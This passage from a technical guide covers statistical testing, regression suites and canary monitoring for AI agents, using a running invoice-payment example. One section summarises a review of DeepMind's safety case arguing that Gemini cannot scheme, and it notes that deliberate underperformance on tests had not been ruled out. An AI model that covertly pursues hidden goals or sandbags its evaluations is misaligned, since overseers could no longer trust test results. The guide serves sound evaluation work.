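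Testing remains impractical even if testers repair faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from a real program, Butler and Finelli estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which combines what someone believed before a test with the test's result. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

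$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 300 passed tests, the formula gives the invoice agent only a 13% chance of handling the next day's 2,000 invoices without a failure. After 42,000 passed tests, its chance of a week without failures is 75%. With no other evidence, an observer must see a billion hours without failure to have even odds that the next billion will also be failure-free.

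Engineers often get reliable systems out of unreliable parts by duplicating them. If two agents each wrongly approve one invoice in 100, and their failures are independent, a company that pays only when both approve can expect one bad payment per 10,000 invoices. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. The problem is worse for two agents built on the same model. Pan and colleagues report that such agents have a strong tendency to fail on the same tasks.

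The invoice company's reliability target is much lower than an aircraft's. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can establish even very high reliability for a system that gets few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. The company can run many test invoices in parallel, so 42,000 runs might take less than a day. Checking the results would take much longer, because clerks would need 1,400 hours at two minutes each. If the target were one failure in a billion, the company would need three billion clean tests, or about 4,100 years of invoices.

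### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The argument about very high reliability has since extended to AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, to do so the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that it lacked them.

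Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, objected that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish through black-box testing alone. They also counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests, because nine of them all checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model does not reliably do what the tests measured, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the underlying ability in deployment.

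The objection about overlapping tests is hard to answer, but the one-in-a-billion standard fits less well. The reviewers don't say whether they mean per hour, per task or per deployment, and DeepMind claimed that the model lacked an ability, not that it rarely used one. A few difficult tests can be good evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model performs as well as it can, though the reviewers note that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance.

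One of the review's examples is closer to the invoice agent. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. A failure rate per order would have been a poor measure of that risk, because a single fault caused all the bad orders. The invoice company should consider how many bad payments one fault could cause before anyone noticed.

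### Testing the risky cases

The company can learn more from fewer tests if it knows where failures are likely. Suppose 2% of invoices, or 40 a day, come from a new supplier or list a new bank account. If the agent passes 1,000 independent tests on these invoices, its failure rate on them is probably below 0.3%, or less than one bad payment a week. Random sampling would take about 50,000 tests to include 1,000 such invoices.

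The result doesn't cover the other 1,960 invoices a day. Even if the agent passed 1,000 more tests on those, it could still fail on almost six a day. The company needs some other reason to believe that ordinary invoices are safe, such as a rule in its own code that blocks any payment that doesn't match an order.

Kaur provides a general way to measure the value of a difficult test. Suppose an unacceptable agent fails the test 90% of the time and an acceptable one fails it 10% of the time. One pass then divides the odds that the agent is unacceptable by nine. If the failure rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, as they might be on ordinary prompts, the same evidence would take about 4,400 consecutive passes. But if both kinds of agent fail the difficult test 90% of the time, passing it is no evidence at all. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and an integrator would have to estimate its own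 by running the test on agents it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable.

Passing hard cases doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. A bridge that holds 40 tons will also hold 20, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. They see stress testing mainly as an aid to debugging.

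Software can also search for risky inputs. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction that produces the worst behavior, generates variations of those, and repeats. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method needs no access to the model's internals and took as few as 200 evaluations. It needs a score for how bad each answer is, such as its length, because a pass or fail wouldn't show which prompts to keep. The probabilities apply to prompts that the software generates, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

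Importance sampling, a related technique, draws failures more often than they naturally occur and then weights the results to correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does so by making an unsafe version of the model and sampling from that. An integrator can't do this with a closed model, because it involves altering the model's internal activations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that even with full access, the estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original produces.

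### Using earlier evidence

A company that already has reason to trust its agent can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how much weight to give that trust. Suppose it is 80% confident, before testing, that the agent fails on no more than 1 invoice in 100,000, and it wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 1 in 14,000.

The 80% figure leaves open what the company believes about the remaining 20%, so a cautious analyst assumes the worst. The worst case is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 14,000, where a bad agent is most likely to pass. Even then, the company would need about 25,000 clean tests instead of 42,000. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) uses it to find the worst-case probability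 that a program will run without failure.

The 80% is hard to justify. An integrator can't analyze a closed model the way assessors of ordinary software analyze code, but it can look at how its earlier agents performed. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three successful agents would give 80%. But showing with 95% confidence that just one of them failed on fewer than 1 in 100,000 invoices would take 300,000 runs without a failure, or 150 days of work. The company would also have to argue that the new agent resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

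### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A run of passed tests can still contain evidence of risk. If an agent would pay a suspicious invoice in one attempt out of 50, a single test will probably miss it, but repeated attempts would show that this invoice is riskier than the others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to predict failures that have not yet happened.

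For each input, they measure the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. They convert *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and rank the inputs by score. Among the highest-ranked inputs, the score that only 1 input in *n* exceeds tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of *n*. They fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to larger values of *n*.

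Suppose the company finds that 1 invoice in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of a bad payment, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−3</sup>, so going from 1 invoice in 100 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by three quarters. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.25 for 1 invoice in 10,000, a 0.6% chance, and about −1.7 for 1 in 100,000, a 2% chance.

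Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a serious problem but not to show that an agent meets a target of 1 in 14,000.

Cost is another obstacle for integrators. Most of the experiments used log probabilities, which the strongest closed models generally don't return. Without them, the company would have to run each invoice many times. At 100 runs each, 1,000 invoices would take 100,000 runs, more than twice the 42,000 clean tests that the forecast was supposed to replace. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping early on inputs that are clearly not among the riskiest.

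The forecast also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that the sample has to include the kinds of input that will turn out to be most dangerous, and that the line has to stay straight far beyond the data. They tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

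The invoice company could easily make the same mistake. If a fraudster's request to change a supplier's bank details arrives once in 20,000 invoices, the agent will receive one about every ten days, but a sample of 1,000 invoices will probably contain none. The line would then describe only the ordinary invoices. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast, but a customer of a closed model usually can't do that. The company can still ask its clerks for past frauds and test the agent on those separately.

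## Comparing versions with behavioral regression suites

Each time the invoice company rewrites its agent's system prompt, adds a tool or moves to a newer model, it needs to know whether the agent has got worse. A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that the company runs on both the old and new versions to find out.

A test for ordinary software can require exactly the same output as before, but this doesn't work for agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that repeated runs of one test can differ in their answers, tool calls and reasoning, so an exact comparison would report regressions in an agent that hadn't changed. An exact comparison would also treat old mistakes as correct. If the old version paid a duplicate invoice, a new version that caught the duplicate would fail the test.

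The company should instead compare how often each version meets the specification. If the old version succeeds with probability *p*<sub>old</sub> and the new one with probability *p*<sub>new</sub>, a regression is a fall larger than some margin *δ*:

$$p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}} > \delta$$

The company chooses the margin. One percentage point is 20 invoices a day, which may be tolerable if the agent sends them to a clerk unnecessarily but not if it pays them wrongly.

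### Building the suite

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact, frozen suite of core workflows and past failures, which runs automatically whenever the model or the prompts change. The invoice company's suite might have four parts:

| Part of the suite | Example | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Real traces | 500 past invoices, chosen at random | Compare success rates |
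| Past incidents | An invoice the agent once paid in the wrong currency | Investigate any repeat |
| Forbidden actions | An invoice that asks for payment into an unlisted account | Reject the version after one violation |
| Edge cases | Totals of $4,999, $5,000 and $5,001; a credit note | Compare success rates, separately from the random sample |

Tests for forbidden actions require the least statistical analysis, because a single payment to an unlisted account proves that the new version can make one. The company should still run the old version on the same invoices, because keeping it is no safer if it has the same fault.

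*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression testing of agents, suggests measuring what the tests cover. If the tests trigger only three of an agent's ten tools, they will miss any fault in the other seven.

The suite must not move real money, so the company needs a simulated payment tool that records each request and returns a confirmation. Kohl and colleagues also replace the model with prewritten responses, known as mocks. Developers can then test the surrounding software quickly after every code change, but a mock can't show how a new model behaves.

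An incident is hard to turn into a test because the agent may not repeat the mistake when rerun. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves this by recording every model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then replay some steps from the record and run others live with new code. One of its six examples is an invoice paid in the wrong currency. The test replays the model's faulty request and checks whether the repaired payment tool blocks it.

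The tests caught the fault in all six examples and accepted the repairs. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools. The tests detected 51, and none of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. But these recordings could not have revealed 110 of those 141, because each recording contains only one input. A currency check that worked for euros and failed for yen would pass if the recorded invoice was in euros, so the company should write several variants of each incident.

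All six examples used simulated models. To find out whether a new model would make the same faulty request, the company has to run that model live on the original invoice several times.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old version succeeds on 95% of invoices, and the company wants to notice if the new one succeeds on only 90%. The number of runs it needs for each version is approximately

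$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})+p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})\,]}{\delta^2}$$

In the normal distribution, *z* is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate and 1.282 for 90% power. The 5% is one-sided because the company is looking only for a fall. The square of their sum is about 8.56, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and *δ*² is 0.0025, so *n* is about 470 runs per version.

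| Fall in success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 150 |
| 95% to 90% | 470 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,900 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 25,600 |

In the last row, the failure rate doubles from two mishandled invoices a day to four. Detecting that change takes almost 13 days' worth of invoices for each version. A regression suite of ordinary size can find large drops in common behavior, but it will miss a rare failure that has become twice as frequent.

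The formula assumes independent runs, so the company should use 470 different invoices instead of repeating a few.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

If a test finds no significant fall, the new version may be as good as the old one, or the test may have been too small. The company can tell these cases apart by calculating a confidence interval, a range of falls compatible with the results. The new version passes if the whole range is below the margin. It fails if the whole range is above zero and reaches the margin. If the range includes both zero and the margin, the result is inconclusive.

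With a margin of five percentage points and a 5% error rate at each end of the range, the rule works like this:

| Old version | New version | Range for the fall, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | −5.1 to 5.1 | Inconclusive |
| 95 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 3.1 to 16.9 | Fail |
| 447 of 471 | 447 of 471 | −2.4 to 2.4 | Pass |
| 447 of 471 | 424 of 471 | 2.1 to 7.7 | Fail |

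With 100 runs per version, even identical scores can't rule out a fall of five points.

Bhardwaj uses the same three verdicts but a different rule. A version fails only if the fall is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least as large as the margin. The second condition weakens the test. When the true fall equals the five-point margin, the observed fall will be smaller than the margin about half the time, so the power is about 50% instead of the 90% stated in his theorem, and more runs wouldn't raise it. His advice on inconclusive results is better. He recommends sending them to a person, who can approve the release, reject it or pay for more runs.

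### Stopping early

If an agent fails its first five tests, the company probably doesn't need to run another 465. But if it repeats an ordinary significance test as results come in and stops when the result looks significant, it will raise too many false alarms. Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the company check after every run without the extra false alarms.

The test's score is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the agent succeeded 90% of the time than if it succeeded 95% of the time. The score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, and each failure multiplies it by 0.10/0.05, or 2. The version fails if the score reaches 18, which is the power divided by the false alarm rate (0.90/0.05). It passes if the score falls to 0.105, which is 0.10/0.95.

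Five failures in a row take the score to 32, so the version fails. A pass requires at least 42 successes. The test takes about 120 runs on average if the true rate is 95% and about 115 if it is 90%, while a test with a fixed number of runs would take about 220. Some sequential tests take much longer than average, so the company should set a maximum number of runs and treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive.

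These figures are valid only if the company knows the old version's true success rate. If the 95% was measured over only 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, and the company could be comparing the new version with the wrong rate.

### What AgentAssay's experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested his framework on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The 7,605 trials cost $227. Sequential testing reduced the number of trials per comparison from 100 to 22.

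The saving was so large because every agent in the comparison succeeded every time, so each sequential test passed after the minimum possible number of trials, 22. For an agent with a true success rate of 90%, tested against a 90% standard, Bhardwaj calculates a saving of 52%.

In his most striking result, "behavioral fingerprinting" had 86% detection power while pass/fail testing had 0%. A fingerprint summarizes a run in 14 numbers that describe features such as the tools the agent used, the number of steps, the output length and the cost. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprints of two sets of runs differ.

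The success rate did not fall, so this result doesn't show that fingerprints are better at finding regressions. The pass/fail tests correctly reported no fall, and Bhardwaj recorded this as zero power. The 86% is the proportion of comparisons in which the fingerprints differed. He describes no deliberate change to the agents, so we can't tell how many of those alarms were right. The 86% is also uncertain, since one of the paper's charts gives 79%.

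A difference in fingerprints also isn't always a regression. If the invoice agent began writing longer notes to the clerks, its fingerprint would change even if it still handled every invoice correctly. Fingerprints may help detect a change, but the company would still need to check whether the new behavior is worse.

The trials averaged only 106 to 561 tokens, depending on the model, so the results may not apply to agents that take many steps. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation. The framework's claimed 100% cost saving comes from analyzing stored traces, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that comparing versions requires fresh runs of the new one.

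### Running both versions on the same tasks

Some invoices are harder than others, and if each version gets different invoices, luck in the selection adds noise. The company can remove it by giving both versions the same tasks and looking only at the ones where they disagree. If *D* is the proportion of tasks on which exactly one version succeeds, the number of tasks it needs is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,(D-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

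In the earlier example of a fall from 95% to 90%, *D* is 14% if the two versions' failures are unrelated, and the company still needs about 470 tasks. If the new version fails on every task the old one failed on, plus another 5% of tasks, *D* is only 5% and about 160 tasks are enough.

Suppose the versions disagree on 34 of 400 tasks, with the old version succeeding on 24 of those and the new one on 10. If neither version were better, each disagreement would be like a fair coin flip. The chance of 24 or more heads in 34 flips is 1.2%, so the new version is probably worse.

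The company should also alternate between the versions instead of testing one this week and the other next week, so that any change the provider makes during testing affects both.

### Equal scores, different failures

Suppose the old and new versions each pass 95 of 100 tasks, but no task fails in both. The average is unchanged and the paired test has five disagreements in each direction, so neither shows a decline, even though five tasks that used to work now fail.

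The difference could be chance. If every task has a 95% chance of passing on each run, running the same version twice would produce about five failures each time, and the two runs would usually have no failures in common. Or each version could reliably fail its own five tasks. To find out, the company can run the ten tasks ten more times on each version, for a total of 200 runs. It should ignore the original results because it used them to pick these tasks. If the failures were bad luck, both versions will pass almost every time.

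Real model upgrades do contain changes of this kind. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. Reliable gains and reliable losses occurred together in all nine comparisons:

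| Upgrade and benchmark | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, their method almost never found a reliable change, so chance doesn't explain these changes. But they chose benchmarks with many questions that the models got right only some of the time, and an easier suite would probably show fewer changes. The questions also needed only one response each, whereas an agent works through several steps. Xu and Wu mention a comparison closer to the invoice company's situation. The data company Toloka ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows, five times per task. With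 only five runs, a change on a single task must be drastic to stand out. Even a fall from five successes to two has an 8% probability of arising by chance.

Running each test only once makes comparisons even less reliable. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 questions ten times each, and found that the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. A comparison based on one answer per question missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it reported were noise. The models were small, but the problem applies to any agent whose answers vary.

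Whether the invoice company should accept the new version depends on which tasks changed. If the new version handles five kinds of credit note that the old one sent to clerks, but pays five kinds of duplicate invoice that the old one caught, the company has saved a little labor and lost money. The clerks may also have learned to check the old version's weak spots, and nobody will be checking the new ones.

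The company should therefore judge related tasks as a group. *CASPER* (2026) calls these groups slices and describes them as a compromise between judging each test case separately, which is too noisy, and relying on the total, which is too coarse. In *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), each group matches a deployment risk and has its own threshold, and a result below any threshold triggers a review. Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable, but tasks that required a particular data format were more likely to break. Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its output in an extra layer. The researchers ran each prompt only three to five times, so the results illustrate what can go wrong but don't establish how often it does.

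Strict grading can catch formatting regressions that lenient grading misses. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on following instructions, the average score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored surface formatting. A human reader might not notice the difference, but it would affect an invoice system that requires an exact format.

More groups also mean more false alarms. If the company tests 20 groups at a 5% false alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Holm correction, which Bhardwaj uses, keeps that chance to at most 5% by requiring stronger evidence. With 20 groups, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.25%. Each group then needs more runs, so it makes sense to have only a few groups, based on the clauses that matter most.

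To find out which tasks a new model version makes worse, an integrator has little choice but to run them. Predicting the regressions would take less work, but none of the several signals tested in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) worked best across all tasks and updates. The signals included the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved, and most of them require data that closed models don't provide.

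### Stale suites and tuning to the test

A suite becomes less useful as the business changes. Suppliers adopt new invoice layouts, and if the company raises the approval limit from $5,000 to $8,000, some of the expected results become wrong. The company should regularly add recent invoices and correct or remove outdated tests. It then has to rerun the old version of the agent on the revised suite, because scores from different suites aren't comparable.

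Developers can also make a suite less informative by using it too much. Suppose they try ten prompts, each with a true success rate of 90%, on 100 tasks. The best will score about 94% by luck alone, and the developers will probably choose it. They may also add instructions that fix specific test invoices without improving results on others.

A tuned prompt can improve results on one test set but not on another. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer service software, had to replace the model in its question-answering system. One automatically tuned prompt raised correctness by an estimated 8.0 points on the company's own test set but produced no clear change on a set of public questions, even though the tuning had used questions from the same public collection. The prompt also made the model say "I don't know" more often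 on both sets.

The usual remedy is to hide part of the suite from the developers and use it only to decide on a release. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a procedure with a similar safeguard. Developers run a set of tests on the new model, fix the prompts that fail and repeat until everything passes, then run separate regression tests. The procedure shortened a migration at the company Tursio from a couple of months to a couple of weeks. But developers go back to fixing prompts whenever a regression test fails, so after a few rounds they are tuning to those tests too. The invoice company could avoid this by drawing new hidden invoices for each release.

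### When the provider retires a model

An integrator can postpone most changes until the suite passes, but not a model's retirement. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. On October 14, 2026, however, OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would shut down dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

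Many developers don't migrate in time. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) analyzed public code changes on GitHub and estimated that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Only 40% of these late changes were clearly repairs to a live system, so not all of the applications had broken. Public code also includes many hobby projects, although popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones.

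Longer notice seems to help. About 13% of migrations were late when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, compared with 89% for Anthropic's retirements, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice. But notice length isn't the only factor, since 97% of migrations were late for one OpenAI preview model with six months' notice.

Migrating an agent to another model usually takes more work than changing the model's name in the code. Kim found that the typical change to an application with tools added 63 lines of code, compared with six for one that only sent prompts. Some replacement models rejected settings that the old ones had accepted. Few developers seem to have tested for regressions. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, though some developers may have run one without saying so.

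Verint's migration was more careful. Its system handles 5.3 million chats a month, and Casey and colleagues say they have had to replace models about once a year. They used the outgoing model, Claude 3 Haiku, as the standard for acceptable quality and compared each candidate with it. They also had people grade a sample of answers to account for the automated grader's mistakes. One of the models they chose, Qwen3-32B, scored an estimated 9.8 points higher than Haiku on the company's own questions, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2.

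Correcting for grader errors was important. On Verint's questions, the best automated grader accepted about 90% of correct answers but also 38% of wrong ones. With a grader like that, a true fall from 95% to 90% would look like a fall from 87.9% to 85.2%, and detecting it would take about 2,800 runs per version instead of 470.

After the old model's shutdown date, the company can no longer run it on a new task or repeat a doubtful result, so it should run the full suite on both models while they are still available and save the traces. It should also store the suite on its own systems, because hosted evaluation products can also be shut down. OpenAI's hosted evaluation product, which customers could use to run such tests, had a shutdown date of November 30, 2026.

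## Canary evaluations on the live service

A canary evaluation is a small set of tests that an integrator runs repeatedly on the live service to get early warning of a change. The name comes from the canaries that miners once carried to detect gas. The invoice company needs these tests because it runs its regression suite only when it changes its own agent, and the provider can change the service on any day, sometimes without notice.

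Engineers also use "canary" for three other things. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary release as applying a change to part of a service for a limited time and comparing that part with the rest. A provider may test a new model server this way, and the invoice company could be in the test group without knowing it. A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can keep the files out of training data and researchers can check whether a model has seen them. A canary can also be a decoy credential, such as a fake password. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any attempt to do so suggests an intruder.

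### Designing the tests

The company might send ten test invoices every hour. Those 240 a day, on top of 2,000 real ones, would raise its model bill by about 12%. Running a full regression suite every hour would cost far more. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) kept a daily test of many models affordable by using only about 105 short tasks, graded by exact match. One run costs about $50 and takes up to an hour.

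With so few tests, the choice of tasks matters. Tasks that the agent sometimes fails are the most sensitive to changes at the provider. If a change reduces the odds of success on every task by the same small proportion, the company would need about 25 times as many runs to detect it with an invoice that the agent handles correctly 99% of the time as with one it handles correctly half the time. Inputs on which the model is almost exactly undecided are even more sensitive, but they detect changes that may not affect quality. The company should still include a few ordinary invoices, because a canary set of only odd cases could raise an alarm when normal work is unaffected.

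The tests should also be private. If they become public, they may end up in training data, and a future model could pass them from memory. A dishonest provider could also give the tests special treatment if it recognized them. Identical requests at the top of every hour are easy to recognize, so the company can vary the supplier names and dates and send the invoices at irregular times.

Canary invoices have to take the same route as real ones, with the same reseller, region, endpoint, system prompt, tools and control software. They should differ only at the last step, where the company's own code intercepts the payment. A script that sends a simple question straight to the provider's API would miss any fault elsewhere on the route.

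Finally, organizations should spread the tests over accounts, regions and hours. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked a pinned version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.63 out of 1 and showed no trend over the three months, but scores rose and fell in cycles lasting from nine hours to a week. These cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation, with a swing of 0.14 from highest to lowest.

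Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that the cause is server load, which they couldn't observe. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one question on one model, and the daily rhythm they expected did not appear at exactly 24 hours. It is still a good reason not to run every canary at 6 a.m., because if the company later moved the tests to the afternoon, it might mistake a time-of-day difference for a change in the model.

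### Why testing every hour multiplies false alarms

In a first trial of GardenBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between July 26 and 27, 2026, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the two events are connected. They may be, but scores also varied from day to day in late August, enough that the top three models kept swapping places. A model that passes 80% of 105 tasks has a standard error of up to four percentage points on each day's score, so a slight dip is weak evidence of a connection.

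Frequent testing produces more false alarms. If the company runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every hour, it has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm on the first day and can expect about 36 in a month, so people would soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

Overlapping tests also raise false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common way of monitoring a model grader, comparing its recent scores with a baseline and repeating the significance test whenever a new score arrives. When nothing changed, the method raised a false alarm in 75% of sequences on one dataset and 67% on another. When Li introduced a change into 60 sequences from the first dataset, the method raised an alarm before the change in 16 of them.

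The company does better to accumulate evidence from one hour to the next than to demand much stronger evidence from each hourly test. If it relied on the stricter hourly test, it would miss moderate declines that last for days.

### A cumulative-sum chart, step by step

Suppose the agent normally passes 90% of its canaries, and the company wants to know if the rate falls to 70%. Each hour, as in Wald's test, it calculates how many times more probable the latest result would be at 70% than at 90%. For *s* passes out of ten, the multiplier is

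$$L_n = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^{10-s}$$

Unlike in Wald's test, a score below 1 goes back up to 1 before the next multiplication:

$$M_n = L_n \times \max(M_{n-1},\,1)$$

Statisticians call this a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, because they usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. In the example below, the score starts at 0, the company raises the alarm at 1,000, and the service gets worse just before hour 5.

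| Hour | Passes out of 10 | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 7 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.21 | 5.60 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.65 | 26 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.21 | 31 |
| 9 | 6 | 17.9 | 563 |
| 10 | 7 | 4.65 | 2,618 (alarm) |

No single hour would have justified an alarm, because even a healthy service has an hour with seven or fewer passes more than once a day, and one with six or fewer about once every three days. But six low-scoring hours in a row are unlikely to be due to chance.

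Without the reset, a month of normal results would push the score so close to zero that the service would have to perform badly for about three weeks before the score returned to 1.

The alarm threshold determines how often false alarms occur. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves that if the alarm goes off at a score of 1/*α*, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/*α* steps. With a threshold of 1,000, the company can expect that average to be at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Raising the threshold to 10,000 increases the minimum to more than a year and delays the detection of a fall to 70% by only about an hour and a half.

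The multiplier is an example of an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when nothing has changed. E-values suit continuous monitoring because the company may look at them as often as it likes. If it multiplies them together from a fixed starting date, without resets, and nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This method is right for a question with a starting date, such as whether last night's maintenance made the agent worse. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that allowing repeated looks reduces a test's power. A test with a fixed number of runs would be more likely to detect the same decline, provided that nobody looked at the results early.

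A chart also has to be tuned to the size of the decline it is meant to detect. The score on the chart above tends to rise only if the pass rate falls below about 81%. If the rate falls to 85%, the score tends to shrink between unlucky streaks, and the alarm takes about five days on average, compared with about five hours for a fall to 70%. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the corresponding rule for charts of measurements, which is to set the reference value at half the shift the chart is meant to detect. The company can run several charts, tuned to detect pass rates of 85%, 70% and 40%, and average their scores. Shin and colleagues show that the limit on false alarms still holds for the average.

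The guarantee holds only if a healthy agent passes at least 90% of the time at every hour of the week. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a test of such detectors on real forecasting data that did not meet their assumptions. The detectors raised the alarm in all 135 runs, whatever the threshold. Before relying on a chart, the company should run it on several weeks of results from a period without known problems and count the alarms.

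### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. The company described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*:

| Bug | Began | Effect | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for a much longer context window | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
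| Misconfigured servers | August 25 | Unlikely tokens sometimes appeared, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Compiler fault | August 25–26 | The software sometimes discarded the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 and 12 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request went to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

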